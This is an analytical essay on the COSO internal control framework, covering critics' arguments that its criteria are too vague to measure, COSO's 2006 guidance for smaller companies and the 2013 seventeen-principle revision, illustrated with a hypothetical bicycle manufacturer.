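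For example, two auditors could disagree about whether the owner's signature on the bicycle company's cheques makes up for poorly separated duties, and both could cite COSO.

Leech and Gupta overstated what COSO had intended. They pointed out that before 2002 few internal auditors told their boards how the company compared with COSO's criteria, and few outside auditors mentioned the five components in their letters to management. This is evidence of how people used the framework, but it reveals little about the framework's purpose. COSO offered its components as criteria for judging effectiveness, although it wrote mainly for voluntary self-assessment, where a doubtful answer had much milder consequences for a company than it did under Section 404.

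The argument depends mostly on the claim that assessors will disagree. Leech and Gupta believed that this "can be empirically proven", but they did not prove it. They quoted three comments from a NASDAQ survey of March 2005. One respondent complained that each audit firm had its own definitions and process models, and another that the firms, lacking an agreed standard, tried to outdo each other to be safe. These comments are mostly about audit methods, and two firms can disagree about how many payments to test while agreeing about what COSO requires.

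The letter also mentions field tests in one line, with no numbers and no description of what the testers did. That line is about whether people agree on how serious a weakness is, which is a different question. The PCAOB's Auditing Standard No. 2, then in force, used the phrases "more than inconsequential" and "more than remote" to grade the size and likelihood of a possible error. Those grades matter because a single material weakness makes the controls ineffective. Two auditors could agree that the bicycle company should not let one clerk both add suppliers and pay them, yet reach opposite conclusions because only one of them considers the chance of a large error remote. Clearer control criteria would not settle that disagreement, but COSO is partly responsible for it because its own glossary made the material weakness a criterion for financial reporting.

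Leech and Gupta also applied a stricter standard than the SEC did. They doubted that anyone could decide the question "unequivocally" and "on a consistently repeatable basis", whereas the SEC asked for reasonable consistency. If nine out of ten auditors agreed about a company, the framework would fail the critics' standard but might well meet the SEC's. The critics' prediction was plausible, but in 2005 they had no published data to support it. Researchers have since run experiments on how far assessors agree.

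### What the text gives an assessor

Leech made a more detailed case in a late-2006 chapter, *COSO ― Is “it” fit for purpose?*. He called the SEC's acceptance of the framework a "massive untested assumption" and went through the four attributes of suitable criteria in turn. On measurement, he objected that the framework has no weights or scores and offers very little help in turning qualitative observations into a verdict of "effective" or "ineffective". It discusses the example senior managers set, but gives few specifics on how to tell whether ethics controls work or whether the accounting staff are competent enough.

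The 1992 text supports him on both points. COSO warned that a written code of conduct does not ensure that employees follow it, even if the company can show that they received and understood it. It said that senior managers' behavior and the punishment of violations matter more. This is sensible advice, but it discounts the evidence on which two assessors could most easily agree. On competence, COSO left management to decide what knowledge each job requires, adding that nobody needs an electrical engineer to change a light bulb. That gives an assessor little help in deciding whether the bicycle company's chief accountant is good enough.

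Leech's other objections to the text are weaker. He argued that the framework has an auditor's bias, because auditors wrote it and because quality engineers and risk managers rarely use the term "internal control". That may explain the vocabulary, but it doesn't show that the framework favours one verdict over another. He also thought it incomplete on fraud and computer systems, mainly because many companies turned to other guidance for both. But COSO did cover both subjects, though thinly. It discussed computer controls and listed pressures that lead to false accounts, including unrealistic short-term targets and bonus plans with upper and lower cut-offs.

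COSO kept the framework general so that it could apply to entities as different as a bank, a bicycle manufacturer and a family firm. Such criteria cannot specify who must sign which documents. "No two entities will, or should, have the same internal control system," COSO wrote in 1992, and in 2006 it urged the SEC not to impose a checklist.

Only some of the framework's vagueness can be excused. Some readers of the 1991 draft wanted COSO to require a majority of outside directors on every board, which any two assessors could have checked by counting. COSO refused, partly because smaller companies might struggle to attract or pay for so many, and asked instead for a "critical mass" of outside directors, which would normally mean more than one. But it acknowledged that large companies do not usually have this difficulty, so it could have required a majority at large companies and kept the looser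 wording for the rest.

However, a company can meet an exact rule without achieving its purpose. Suppose the rule requires a majority of outside directors. A chief executive could meet it by filling the board with friends from outside the company, and that board may never ask a difficult question. Assessors would agree that the company had met the rule but would learn little about whether the board was doing its job.

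### Who decides when the criteria do not

Management and the auditor must each conclude that the controls are either effective or ineffective. Leech and Gupta thought COSO's criteria could not support that conclusion, and that auditors were relying on their own subjective views instead. The SEC had given managers no practical guidance on grading weaknesses, so companies used the rules the PCAOB had written for auditors. A manager who disagreed with the auditor's reading of those rules risked an adverse opinion in the company's first report.

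Suppose the bicycle company's auditor wants a second person to approve every new supplier, and the finance director thinks a monthly review is enough. COSO's text doesn't settle the matter. Because the auditor can threaten an adverse opinion and the finance director can only argue, the director will probably give in and the company will pay for the extra approvals. Leech and Gupta reported that nearly all the largest audit firms had set minimum numbers of tests and often made companies meet them in their own testing, however good the companies' work was. One client complained that his auditors were "printing money on my paper".

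Leech and Gupta did not accuse the auditors of misconduct. An auditor who approved bad controls faced lawsuits and criticism from the PCAOB's inspectors, while the client paid for any excess caution. Precise criteria wouldn't remove those incentives, so vagueness can't fully explain the cost. The SEC later answered the complaint that managers had no guidance of their own by publishing some in 2007.

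As further evidence of excess caution, the letter cited hundreds of companies that reported material weaknesses but still received clean opinions on their accounts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a material weakness means that a large error could get through, and the auditor can still check the figures directly and find that none did.

The Institute of Management Accountants (2006), one of COSO's five sponsors, told the SEC that the framework failed the tests of consistent measurement and completeness and could not guide managers or auditors to a verdict of effective or ineffective. It had raised the matter with COSO's board the previous September. Criticism from a sponsor carries some weight, but this was not independent confirmation, because the institute relied on a survey by Gupta and was proposing its own framework. It still praised COSO's text as a broad account of what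 good control is.

### Scores in place of a verdict

Leech and Gupta preferred the method behind the Malcolm Baldrige award, an American prize for quality management. Baldrige examiners score a company's quality programme on several dimensions with different weights, up to a total of 1,000 points, rather than declaring it effective or ineffective. The company learns where it did badly and what it might improve, which it could not learn from a rating of "not effective".

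Scores also show how closely assessors agree. If two assessors give the bicycle company 690 and 730 points, they broadly agree, but under a pass-or-fail rule with the line at 700 they would reach opposite verdicts. Much of the apparent disagreement about controls may come from assessors who hold similar views of a company but fall on either side of such a line.

But scoring still requires judgement. An assessor has to decide whether the control environment deserves 120 points or 160, and the framework's author has to choose the weights. Using the same weights for everybody would make assessors more consistent, even if the weights were wrong.

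Spreading the judgement over more items helps only to the extent that the errors are unrelated. Suppose an assessor's mark for one item typically differs by 10 points out of 100 from what a large panel would give. Over 25 equally weighted items, unrelated errors mostly cancel, and the average is off by about 2 points (10 divided by the square root of 25). But some assessors are lenient or harsh on every item. If that tendency accounts for half the variance in these errors, the average is still off by about 7 points, and adding more items barely reduces it. Neither the letter nor Leech's chapter includes figures on how closely Baldrige examiners agree, so the critics had not shown that their own model met the standard they applied to COSO.

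A total can also hide a serious fault. The bicycle company might earn 180 points out of 200 for each of four components but only 40 for control activities, because one clerk can invent a supplier and pay it. Its total would still look respectable, at 760 out of 1,000. COSO avoids this by requiring all five components. A scoring system could set a minimum for each component, but assessors could then disagree about five pass marks. COSO has not adopted scores, and in its template for the 2013 framework assessors answer yes or no for each principle, "using judgment".

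Section 404 would probably need a cutoff even if controls were scored. An investor can use a score of 690, but a regulator has to set a minimum if it wants to forbid companies from calling bad controls effective. Scores are better used alongside the verdict, to show how close the decision was.

### Reporting the risk that remains

Leech and Gupta wanted a larger change: to stop arguing about whether controls are effective and instead report residual risk, the risk that remains with the controls in place. A company would start with a line in its accounts, such as the value of its stock, and list what could make that figure wrong. It would rank those risks before identifying the controls that address the most important ones. It would then record where the controls were likely to fall short, and management and the audit committee would decide whether they could accept the remaining risk.

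At the bicycle company, the accounts might include steel tubing that does not exist. Staff count the tubing in the main warehouse every year, but nobody counts what the company stores with a subcontractor. A residual-risk report would state this and estimate how much tubing is involved. The auditor could then count it. Such a report would be far more useful to her than an assurance that controls over stock are effective, and it could save the company from documenting dozens of procedures that have little to do with the risk.

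Under this plan, the auditor would examine how management prepared the report and test whether its contents were reliable. If she found that someone had deliberately misstated a control, she would report it to senior management and the audit committee. She would report major faults in the assessment to the SEC.

"Acceptable" is no easier to measure than "effective", and management would decide what counts as acceptable. The Treadway Commission had found managers overriding controls in many of its fraud cases. A finance director who is inflating the stock figure will not report her own fraud as a risk, and an auditor who no longer forms her own view of the controls has less reason to look for it. Under the proposal, the report would go to senior management, the audit committee and the auditor, so shareholders would not necessarily see the estimates. Residual-risk reporting seems more useful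 for directing the audit than for replacing an independent opinion on the controls.

### When the detail is the problem

Matthew Leitch, a former controls audit specialist at PricewaterhouseCoopers, also found COSO's definition of internal control too broad and most of its components vague. But in *Why the COSO Frameworks Need Improvement* (2005), he considered these problems minor compared with those in the control matrices in *Evaluation Tools*, the most concrete part of the set. Auditors and companies had copied the matrices' format to comply with Section 404, and he estimated that hundreds of thousands of such tables already existed.

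Leitch found four faults in the format:

- The objectives come from a simplified picture of the business. "Raise a bill" may be one row in the table but involve half a dozen computer systems, and controls can be missing at any point where data passes between them.
- The table does not yield a usable list of controls, because the same control appears beside several objectives, often in different words.
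- People tire of writing a control out repeatedly and leave it off some rows, so the table understates how much control there is.
- Many controls never appear at all, and nothing in the table reveals that they are absent.

At the bicycle company, the software that matches invoices to orders and deliveries helps prevent payments for missing goods, at wrong prices or on duplicate invoices. A clerk may list this control in the matrix three times, worded differently each time, or only once, which makes two objectives look unprotected. Leitch said that whenever he rewrote such matrices by type of control, he found large gaps, usually important ones. He didn't publish the rewritten matrices or say how many he had tried.

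He wanted COSO to withdraw the tools until it had something better, and doubted that anyone reviewing the draft could have foreseen how companies would use them. Yet some readers of the 1991 draft had worried about something similar. COSO said the tools were optional, but companies copied the format anyway.

Leitch's criticism complicates the case against abstraction. The matrices were specific and easy to fill in and check, but by his account they still gave a poor picture of the controls. Two assessors could agree that every box had an entry and both overlook the same missing control.

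In a letter to the SEC, also dated 1 April 2005, Leitch (2005) wrote that companies and auditors were checking whether controls "look as if they should be effective". He suggested that they also measure results by counting the errors that staff had found, customers' complaints about their bills, and the cash that nobody could match to an invoice. He acknowledged that such figures do not reveal the size of undiscovered errors and fraud, though he thought they rise and fall with that risk. He also acknowledged that the method works best for processes with many transactions.

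Two assessors should easily agree on a count of billing complaints, so this may be the most measurable of the critics' proposals. But a low error count may mean either that staff make few mistakes or that nobody looks for them. Counts are also of little use for rare events, such as a chief executive ordering a false entry at year-end.

COSO tried to supply more useful detail in its 2006 guidance for smaller companies, but Leitch (2006) reported that some of these companies found the guidance so vague that it might create more work. Leech was still raising his objections when COSO later released a draft of its revised framework. According to Compliance Week, some critics of that draft wanted COSO to start over.

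## COSO's first answer: the 2006 guidance for smaller companies

Vague criteria cost small companies the most relative to their revenue. The American Electronics Association, a trade group, estimated in 2005 that companies with a market value below $100 million would spend 2.55 percent of their revenue on Section 404, compared with 0.06 percent for companies worth more than $5 billion. Most of the smallest companies had not yet had to report because the SEC kept postponing their deadline. The SEC Advisory Committee on Smaller Public Companies, which reproduced these figures in its April 2006 final report, wanted to excuse most small companies from some or all of Section 404 until someone wrote a framework that suited them.

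### The complaint and COSO's reply

The committee put much of the blame on a lack of guidance. It wrote that COSO's framework gave managers criteria but did not explain how to document and test controls or evaluate faults. It added that neither the PCAOB's standard for auditors, which managers had borrowed, nor any other source clearly defined adequate controls for a smaller company.

With better instructions, the bicycle manufacturer's finance director would know how many payments to test, but whether two accounts clerks and a watchful owner are enough would still depend on the criteria.

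The committee thought small companies work differently from large ones. Their staff hold several jobs, so duties are hard to separate, and their procedures change so often that documents go out of date. A founder who supervises everything can override any control but, if honest, is also likely to notice an error. The committee recommended exempting the smallest companies, with revenue under $125 million, from Section 404, and many with revenue up to $250 million from its requirement for auditor involvement. Three members dissented. The committee also observed that COSO had in effect become a standard setter without the funding or structure of one.

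At the request of the SEC's chief accountant, COSO had already hired PricewaterhouseCoopers in January 2005 to write guidance for smaller companies. It released a draft that October. Charles Landes, who represented the AICPA on COSO's board, told CFO, a magazine for finance executives, that the board had not wanted to create a "COSO-lite". The draft drew 176 responses. The PCAOB thought some of its examples might be inappropriate or impractical for the smallest companies, and the audit firm Deloitte & Touche found many of the examples too generic.

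COSO (2006) rejected a separate framework for smaller companies in a letter to the SEC dated 16 May 2006 and signed by COSO's chairman, Larry Rittenberg. If one clerk at the bicycle company both orders the steel and pays for it, the risk of theft is the same under any framework. COSO argued that managers could reduce such risks cheaply by reviewing reports and reconciliations themselves, and that investors benefit when companies of every size apply the same standard. It also cited research it had sponsored on fraud cases from 1987 to 1997, which found that the companies were generally small and that the chief executive was involved in 72 percent of the cases.

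Those figures are a good reason to expect small companies to have controls, but weaker evidence that COSO's criteria would stop such frauds, because the chief executive is best placed to override the controls. COSO recommended an active board as the main defence.

COSO gave less guidance on what counts as adequate. It wrote that controls are adequate if the five components, taken as a whole, achieve reliable financial reporting. The committee wanted to know how much control that takes at a small company, and COSO's answer does not help the finance director decide.

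### Twenty principles and the detail beneath them

COSO published the final text, *Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2006), that summer in three volumes: an executive summary for directors and senior managers, guidance for the managers who build or assess controls, and evaluation tools.

The draft had twenty-six principles. Some readers complained of repetition, so COSO cut the number to twenty. It merged three principles on information and communication into one and two on monitoring into one, and absorbed three on roles and responsibilities into others. Of the final twenty, seven belong to the control environment, three to risk assessment, four to control activities, four to information and communication, and two to monitoring.

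COSO said it had drawn all twenty principles from the 1992 framework, which the guidance neither replaced nor modified. Some add very little. The 1992 framework listed "management's philosophy and operating style" as a factor, and the 2006 guidance made it a principle that these support effective control. Others are more useful. Under Principle 10, a company explicitly considers how fraud could distort its accounts, so an assessor can at least look for a record that it did.

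Beneath each principle COSO listed attributes (characteristics that support it), approaches (ways to apply it) and examples, mostly from real businesses. Principle 13, on policies and procedures, shows how the levels fit together:

- Principle: the company establishes and communicates policies for reliable financial reporting, and has procedures that carry them out.
- Attributes: there are six. Staff perform the procedures on time, for instance, and investigate exceptions.
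- Approach: management writes its policies in a standard format that covers their purpose, who is responsible and how to handle exceptions.
- Example: at a distributor of personal care products, a payables clerk may approve payments up to $500, the controller up to $2,500, the chief financial officer up to $20,000 and the chief executive up to $100,000. Anything larger goes to the board.

If the bicycle company adopts those limits, an assessor can sample forty payments and check who approved each one. If only the controller approved a $3,200 invoice for tubing, that payment is an exception. Two assessors with the same forty payments should count the same number of exceptions. They could also look for large invoices split into payments just under $500 to avoid the controller.

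But COSO did not require those limits, and it gave assessors no way to judge different ones. The test shows only whether the company follows its own policy. If the bicycle company let its clerk approve payments up to $50,000, the staff could follow that policy perfectly and the assessors could still disagree about whether it was any good.

Companies are also freest to ignore the most detailed parts of the guidance. A company that doesn't meet a principle has a control deficiency and must decide how serious the deficiency is. COSO generally expected a company to have each attribute, but accepted that it might apply a principle without all of them. The approaches are optional, and COSO warned readers not to take the examples as best practice. Companies don't have to follow the dollar limits, which assessors could easily agree about, but they do have to satisfy the principle, which is much more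 open to interpretation.

The evaluation tools have the same weakness. COSO turned the attributes into numbered questions, which managers answer with "fully met", "partially met" or "not met". One asks whether the board has a "critical mass" of independent directors, the phrase COSO had used in 1992. A prompt under it asks whether there are at least two, which different assessors can answer consistently. However, COSO presented the tools as purely illustrative, and the main volume refers only to a "critical mass", without the minimum of two.

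### The argument over checklists

COSO deliberately left out firmer requirements. When it released the guidance, Rittenberg called it "guidance, not a cookbook", according to Accounting Today's *COSO issues new guidance on SOX for small companies*. In a letter to the SEC that September, COSO acknowledged that some people wanted more prescriptive rules so that nobody would question their decisions. It urged the agency not to adopt a "check-list type approach", arguing that the right controls depend on a company's circumstances and risks, which its managers should judge.

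The guidance also gives a more practical reason. COSO had noticed that managers who work from generic lists sometimes focus on standard controls unrelated to their own company's risks. For example, a list might require every employee to sign a code of conduct. In its May letter, COSO suggested that a small business might do better to display the code on the factory floor, since the point is for people to act on it.

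This argument is strong against a list of compulsory controls but weaker against a compulsory level of performance. A regulator could let the bicycle company choose its own controls and still specify how large an error those controls may miss, and how often. The definition of a material weakness is an attempt at something like this, but COSO's twenty principles contain no comparable threshold.

Leitch, the former audit specialist who had criticised COSO's control matrices, expected the principles to become a checklist whatever COSO intended. In his November 2006 article, he predicted that auditors would add them to their existing lists, making audits more complicated and raising the standard of control that auditors expected. He also thought every principle was vague about how much was required, and compared COSO's account of effectiveness to defining a long piece of string as one whose length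 is "found to be sufficient". He argued that COSO could not have relaxed its requirements for small companies even if it had wanted to, because it had never set a definite standard.

A principle can be both too vague and likely to become a requirement. An auditor can easily ask whether staff carry out procedures "thoughtfully" and "conscientiously", two words from the attributes of principle 13, and demand evidence without knowing how much would be enough. The company would then have more to document and still not know when to stop.

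Leitch gave no figures for audit costs. He based his prediction on his view that new guidance almost never makes audits cheaper. The history of COSO's optional 1992 evaluation tools supports him.

Ernst & Young (2006), one of the large audit firms, shared his concern. It told the SEC that some of COSO's wording, such as the statement that the principles "cannot be compromised", could in practice create "a new framework of 20 essential control principles". The firm feared that companies and auditors would organise their work around all twenty, and wanted to know whether a company could miss one and still have effective controls. Its worry deserves some weight because its staff would be doing many of the audits.

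COSO had more or less answered the question in an appendix. It rejected a suggestion from some readers of the draft that small companies could skip the less important principles. But it added that a company lacking a principle does not necessarily have ineffective controls, because the deficiency may fall short of a material weakness. This position is coherent, but an auditor who expects a PCAOB inspection would understandably treat all twenty principles as compulsory. In 2013 COSO made seventeen principles part of its test of effectiveness. Leitch was therefore right that the list would become more binding, although COSO made the change openly instead of leaving it to auditors' habits.

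### Whether the criteria became more measurable

The guidance did not fully explain how managers should assess their controls. Ernst & Young wrote that it was not sufficient for a Section 404 assessment, and listed subjects that COSO had mostly left out, such as how to identify the accounts that matter and how to assess a company with several sites. COSO largely agreed. In its September letter to the SEC, dated the same day as Ernst & Young's, COSO wrote that managers needed more help evaluating their controls, and offered to start another project.

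The SEC did not regard this as a defect in the framework. Its *Concept Release Concerning Management's Reports on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2006) distinguished between a framework that identifies the parts of internal control and guidance on how to assess them. The SEC planned to write the guidance itself, and did so in 2007. The distinction is sensible, since a framework can define internal control without explaining how to assess it. But it addresses only half of the advisory committee's complaint, because managers also didn't know how much control was enough.

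The guidance addressed that point mostly with examples. One of the most detailed describes a $100 million maker of optical products where two purchasing staff can each place orders of up to $5,000 without prior review. Four other people compensate for this. One clerk reports unusual deliveries, another tracks stock levels, and a third matches invoices to orders and deliveries before the company pays. The controller reviews purchases priced more than 15 percent above the average cost. Management concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable.

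COSO did not explain why. An assessor at the bicycle company can't tell from this example whether the conclusion would change if the controller looked only at prices 30 percent above average, or if nobody tracked the stock. She also can't be sure that the example suits a company of her client's size. COSO declined to define "smaller" by revenue or any other figure, saying that was a job for regulators. Leitch objected that the examples could work only if COSO tied them to company size.

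The principles made the criteria somewhat more measurable by specifying what an assessment has to cover. Under the 1992 text, one assessor might examine how managers think about fraud while another gave it little attention, and both could say they had reviewed risk assessment. Two assessors using the 2006 guidance would have to ask about fraud, and both should record a deficiency if the managers had never considered it. They would probably agree less often about whether the managers had considered it well enough. COSO discussed drafts with several companies and revised the text in response, but it did not report a trial in which separate assessors applied the twenty principles to the same company.

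## COSO's second answer: seventeen principles and the "present and functioning" test

COSO began revising the 1992 framework by asking its users what they would change. More than 750 replied between December 2010 and September 2011, and a large majority wanted an update but not an overhaul. PricewaterhouseCoopers wrote the new text because COSO had given the firm's predecessor, Coopers & Lybrand, first refusal on any future revision. A fifteen-member advisory council commented on the drafts. COSO (2013) listed seven of the members under accounting and consulting firms and none under investors. The SEC and the PCAOB sent observers.

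COSO published the new edition in May 2013. It kept the five components, changed the definition of internal control only slightly, and widened the reporting category to cover internal and non-financial reports as well as published accounts. The most important change for an assessor is a list of seventeen principles. Under the 1992 text, a company had to show that the five components were present and functioning. It now has to show this for every relevant principle too.

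| Component | Principles, in brief |
|---|---|
| Control environment | 1. The organisation shows commitment to integrity and ethical values. 2. The board is independent of management and oversees internal control. 3. Management sets up reporting lines, authority and responsibilities. 4. The organisation attracts, develops and keeps competent people. 5. It holds people accountable for their part in internal control. |
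| Risk assessment | 6. It states its objectives clearly enough to identify the risks to them. 7. It identifies and analyses those risks. 8. It considers the potential for fraud. 9. It identifies and assesses changes that could significantly affect internal control. |
| Control activities | 10. It chooses and develops controls that bring risks down to acceptable levels. 11. It does the same for general controls over technology. 12. It puts controls into practice through policies and procedures. |
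| Information and communication | 13. It obtains or produces relevant, good-quality information. 14. It tells its own people what they need to know for internal control. 15. It communicates with outsiders about matters that affect internal control. |
| Monitoring | 16. It evaluates whether the components are present and functioning. 17. It reports deficiencies in good time to the people who must correct them. |

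COSO presented the principles as concepts already in the 1992 text. Burns and Simer (2012), in *Update on the project to enhance COSO's Internal Control — Integrated Framework*, matched each draft principle to a passage in the original and found that this was mostly true. The exception was Principle 8, on assessing fraud risk, which they concluded the original did not directly address. Its closest match was the later addendum on protecting assets. Both worked at the audit firm Deloitte, and Burns sat on COSO's advisory council, so she had no obvious reason to look for gaps. COSO had first made fraud risk a principle in its 2006 guidance for smaller companies.

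COSO presumes that all seventeen principles are relevant to every organisation and expects exceptions to be rare. For example, a firm that hardly uses computers might argue that Principle 11 is not relevant to its controls.

### Points of focus

Under each principle, COSO lists points of focus, which are characteristics that usually matter to that principle. Planning for succession, for example, is a point of focus under Principle 4, on competence. Management may drop a point that doesn't suit the company, reword it or add others. In one of COSO's worked cases, management removes the succession point because another point now covers the subject. Management also rewords a point under Principle 5 to cover who would stand in for each person responsible for a control.

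COSO does not require management to assess separately whether the points of focus are in place. Management still needs persuasive evidence for its conclusion about the principle, so the bicycle manufacturer could not satisfy Principle 4 by crossing out every point of focus under it.

In the first draft, COSO called these characteristics "attributes" and presumed that a company would have them. Some readers feared that auditors and regulators would turn them into a checklist, while others couldn't tell whether they were requirements. COSO renamed them "points of focus", dropped the presumption and moved them out of the chapter on effectiveness. These changes made clear that the points aren't requirements, but they also mean that two assessors can use different points of focus for the same principle and both be following the framework.

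### From a deficiency to a verdict

COSO does not prescribe a process for assessing controls. It does offer optional templates, and these follow a definite order.

The assessor starts with deficiencies, which are shortcomings that make the organisation less likely to achieve an objective. Suppose warehouse staff at the bicycle company are supposed to record deliveries the same day but often take a week. The assessor enters this under Principle 12, on policies and procedures, and provisionally decides whether it is major. If an accounts clerk always phones the warehouse before paying an invoice, the assessor can count that as a compensating control. She then considers all the deficiencies under the principle together, because several minor ones can add up to a major one.

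Next she decides whether the principle is present and whether it is functioning. It is "present" if it exists in the design and implementation of the control system, and "functioning" if it continues to exist in the way people run that system. The bicycle company might set up a monthly report of control failures to its audit committee in January, then stop sending it in June when the internal auditor leaves. In December an assessor could find Principle 17 present but not functioning. A principle can be present and functioning without being applied to the highest standard, because COSO lets management weigh costs against benefits.

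The answers then roll up to the component. If a relevant principle is not present and functioning, its component can't be either.

Even when all five components pass, management must decide whether they operate together. According to COSO, management can demonstrate this by showing that each component is present and functioning and that the deficiencies across components do not add up to a major deficiency. COSO gives the example of a manufacturer that has adopted new technology and has to meet a customer's strict quality limits. Poor training shows up as a deficiency in four of the five components. Management passes each component at first, but then finds that the four deficiencies together amount to a major deficiency and concludes that the system is not effective. It would then probably revise its assessments of the individual components.

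One major deficiency rules out an "effective" conclusion, because COSO does not allow strength in one principle or component to make up for a major deficiency in another. The 1992 framework accepted trade-offs between components, and the current one still leaves some room for offsetting, because management may count controls from other principles before it decides whether a deficiency is major. In COSO's example, a company seems to fall short on Principle 8, but its controls over authority (Principle 3) and accountability (Principle 5) may allow management to find Principle 8 present and functioning. The ban on offsetting applies only after management has called a deficiency major, so a manager who wants an "effective" conclusion can offset the deficiency before classifying it.

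COSO's definitions are also partly circular. A major deficiency is one that "severely reduces" the likelihood of achieving an objective. COSO adds that a major deficiency exists when management determines that a component and a relevant principle are not present or functioning. Yet in the templates, management marks a principle as not present because it has a major deficiency. This leaves assessors with only the word "severely" to guide them, and COSO does not attach a probability or an amount of money to it.

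### The bonus example

In one detailed case in the templates, a company's senior managers earn much of their income from sales bonuses, which may put them under excessive pressure to meet targets and produce favourable internal financial reports. There is no evidence that anyone has considered this pressure or set up controls against it. Management judges this a major deficiency under Principle 5, on accountability. Principle 5 therefore fails, and so do the control environment and the whole system.

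The rest of the entry for Principle 5 is mostly favourable. The board reviews responsibilities for controls every year. It judges managers through discussion as well as numbers, and each quarter it reviews how the company has rewarded or disciplined people for their work on controls. For most staff, rewards depend partly on that work. A lenient assessor could argue that these practices make up for the bonus plan, and COSO does not explain why they aren't enough.

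The company's record on ethics may have been the deciding factor. It has published an ethics policy, but it gives no formal training on it, does not check whether individuals follow it and deals with breaches case by case. Management considers each deficiency minor on its own but the combination major, so Principle 1 fails as well. In the entry for the bonus plan, COSO refers back to these deficiencies, because the managers have a reason to cheat and the company has not made clear that cheating is unacceptable.

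In the same case, the company has also taken on business partners, outside service providers and new product lines without updating its oversight to match. Management calls this deficiency important but not major, because the changes affect only a small part of the business. COSO does not give a figure for "small", or for how large a bonus has to be before pay is "heavily weighted" towards sales.

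If the board's pay committee had instead spent an hour discussing the pressure the bonus plan would create, recorded the discussion in its minutes, and approved the plan unchanged, assessors could disagree about whether the deficiency was still major. One could decide that it wasn't, since the directors knew the risk and weighed it against the benefit of rewarding sales. Another could think it just as serious as before, because the managers would have the same reason to inflate their figures. Both could cite COSO's explanation, which mentions the absence of both consideration and mitigating controls but doesn't say whether the absence of only one would make the deficiency major. If the company had no other major deficiency, this judgment would determine whether the whole system was considered effective.

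### When the law sets the threshold

COSO could use its own term, "major deficiency", in the bonus case because the case concerns internal reports. A Section 404 report uses "material weakness" instead. Where a law or regulation has its own grades of severity, COSO tells management to use only those grades. For companies that report to the SEC, the grades are control deficiency, significant deficiency and material weakness. If there is a material weakness, the controls are not effective under either COSO's framework or the SEC's rule. If no deficiency is that severe, management can still conclude that the controls are effective.

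Management can also reason in reverse, from a material weakness to the principles that failed, as in another of COSO's cases. A company had left one small division with few financial controls to encourage its entrepreneurial spirit. During the year the division grew until it brought in a significant part of the company's revenue, but nobody added the missing controls. Management identifies a material weakness because there was a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts would get through, although nobody had found one. It then concludes that Principle 10 failed because the division lacked controls over revenue, and Principle 9 because nobody had responded to the division's growth.

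The verdict in this case depends on the possible error in the accounts, and COSO's principles help explain it. They also require the company to correct the risk assessment that missed the division's growth, as well as add the controls over revenue. An assessor using only a list of transaction controls might have stopped at adding the revenue controls, leaving the company likely to make the same mistake in its next fast-growing division.

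A material weakness is easier to judge than a major deficiency, because the assessor can compare a possible error with the size of the accounts. But the definition suits some principles better than others. Suppose the bicycle company pays its sales managers the same kind of bonus, which gives them a reason to record January's sales in December. For the Section 404 report, the assessor must decide whether this leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error that nobody would catch in time. If finance staff who earn no bonus check every large sale against the delivery record, she may well decide there is none. The bonus plan could then pass, although a very similar plan failed in COSO's case.

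The decision is harder if the finance director also earns the bonus and can overrule the staff who check the sales. The 2013 framework does not explain what a material weakness in integrity would consist of, a question Winters and Guy raised in 1992. COSO acknowledged that its templates were not designed to satisfy legal criteria for grading deficiencies. Most of its worked cases, including the one about bonuses, therefore illustrate a threshold that companies may not use in their Section 404 reports.

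### The argument over the draft

COSO released its first draft on 19 December 2011 and took comments until the end of March 2012. The letters it received contained more than 1,000 comments. COSO reported that readers disagreed about whether the changes would make it harder for internal control to be judged effective.

COSO argued that the principles only clarified what the 1992 text already required, and made it easier to see what an assessment covered and what it missed. It did not expect managers' conclusions under Section 404 to change. But it conceded that some companies might have read the original text differently than its board did, and that their systems might not clearly demonstrate all the principles. This concession partly supports the critics who thought the 1992 text was too open to interpretation.

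The Center for Audit Quality (2012) welcomed the principles, but warned that a company might reach a different conclusion depending on which version of the framework it used. If so, the principles do more than clarify the framework. The center also objected to the draft's description of a present and functioning principle as one operating within a "range of acceptability". COSO had not explained where the range began or ended, or given any examples. The center expected this to produce "inconsistent effectiveness assessments".

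The center's governing board included the heads of the largest audit firms. Its chairman also led PricewaterhouseCoopers, which wrote the draft framework, although the letter did not necessarily represent the views of any one firm. Given these ties to the framework, the center had little reason to exaggerate the risk that assessors would disagree.

The AICPA, one of COSO's sponsors, raised the same problem. *AICPA seeks some changes to COSO's updated framework proposal* (Journal of Accountancy, 2012) reports that it asked COSO to explain, with examples, how the range related to reasonable assurance and to an acceptable level of risk. The center is affiliated with the AICPA, so the two letters are not fully independent evidence.

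COSO's chairman, David Landsittel, said in Journal of Accountancy's *COSO postpones release of internal control framework until 1Q 2013* (2012) that COSO planned to clarify the phrase. In the revised draft it released that September, COSO dropped the phrase from the chapter on effectiveness and explained instead that a principle could pass without the highest level of performance, and that management should balance costs and benefits. The change removed an undefined term but did not set a limit. Some readers had suggested a somewhat firmer test, that controls are effective only if they reduce risk to an acceptably low level. COSO declined because this might pre-empt management's judgement and be too restrictive for some objectives.

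The commenters had more success in changing the grades of severity. For objectives other than financial reporting, the first draft divided shortcomings into "major" and "minor" non-conformities. The center thought two grades could not cover the variety of real cases, and that COSO's examples did not adequately explain the difference. It also objected to the draft's use of American legal terms for financial reporting, because companies around the world relied on the framework and American rules might change. COSO replaced these terms with "deficiency" and "major deficiency", and left companies to use legal grades where a law supplied them. The new terms were simpler, but the line between the grades was no clearer.

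FEE (2012), a federation of accountancy institutes in 33 European countries, found the seventeen principles useful but thought the 81 attributes beneath them made the framework more complex and harder for some companies to apply. It also objected to how COSO was run, because the framework had users all over the world but the five American sponsors each chose their own representatives on the board. FEE wanted more countries and groups of users on the board, uniform criteria for appointing members and sustainable funding. It compared COSO with the bodies that write international accounting and auditing standards.

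FEE also complained that COSO had not released its evaluation tools for public comment. COSO released them for comment that September and published a summary of the comments on the first draft, which FEE had also wanted. But the same five associations still supplied the board's members when the final text appeared.

A few critics wanted COSO to start again. Compliance Week quoted posts to governance discussion groups by Dan Clayton, a director at a healthcare audit company, who wrote that it was a perfect time to "scrap everything" and suggested building a new standard around accountability and transparency. His complaint about basing future standards on old ones was reasonable, but assessors would probably find accountability and transparency no easier to measure than a control environment.

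Leech, who had argued in 2005 that the original framework was unfit for assessing controls, now pointed to the 2008 financial crisis. Eight banking and securities regulators had studied the firms involved and found serious failures in governance, risk management and internal control. Leech wrote that executives at nearly all of them had certified that their controls over financial reporting were effective. The certifications gave no warning of the crisis, but that doesn't prove they were wrong, because a bank can take ruinous risks and still report them accurately. To show they were wrong, Leech would have needed evidence of material weaknesses that the firms had missed.

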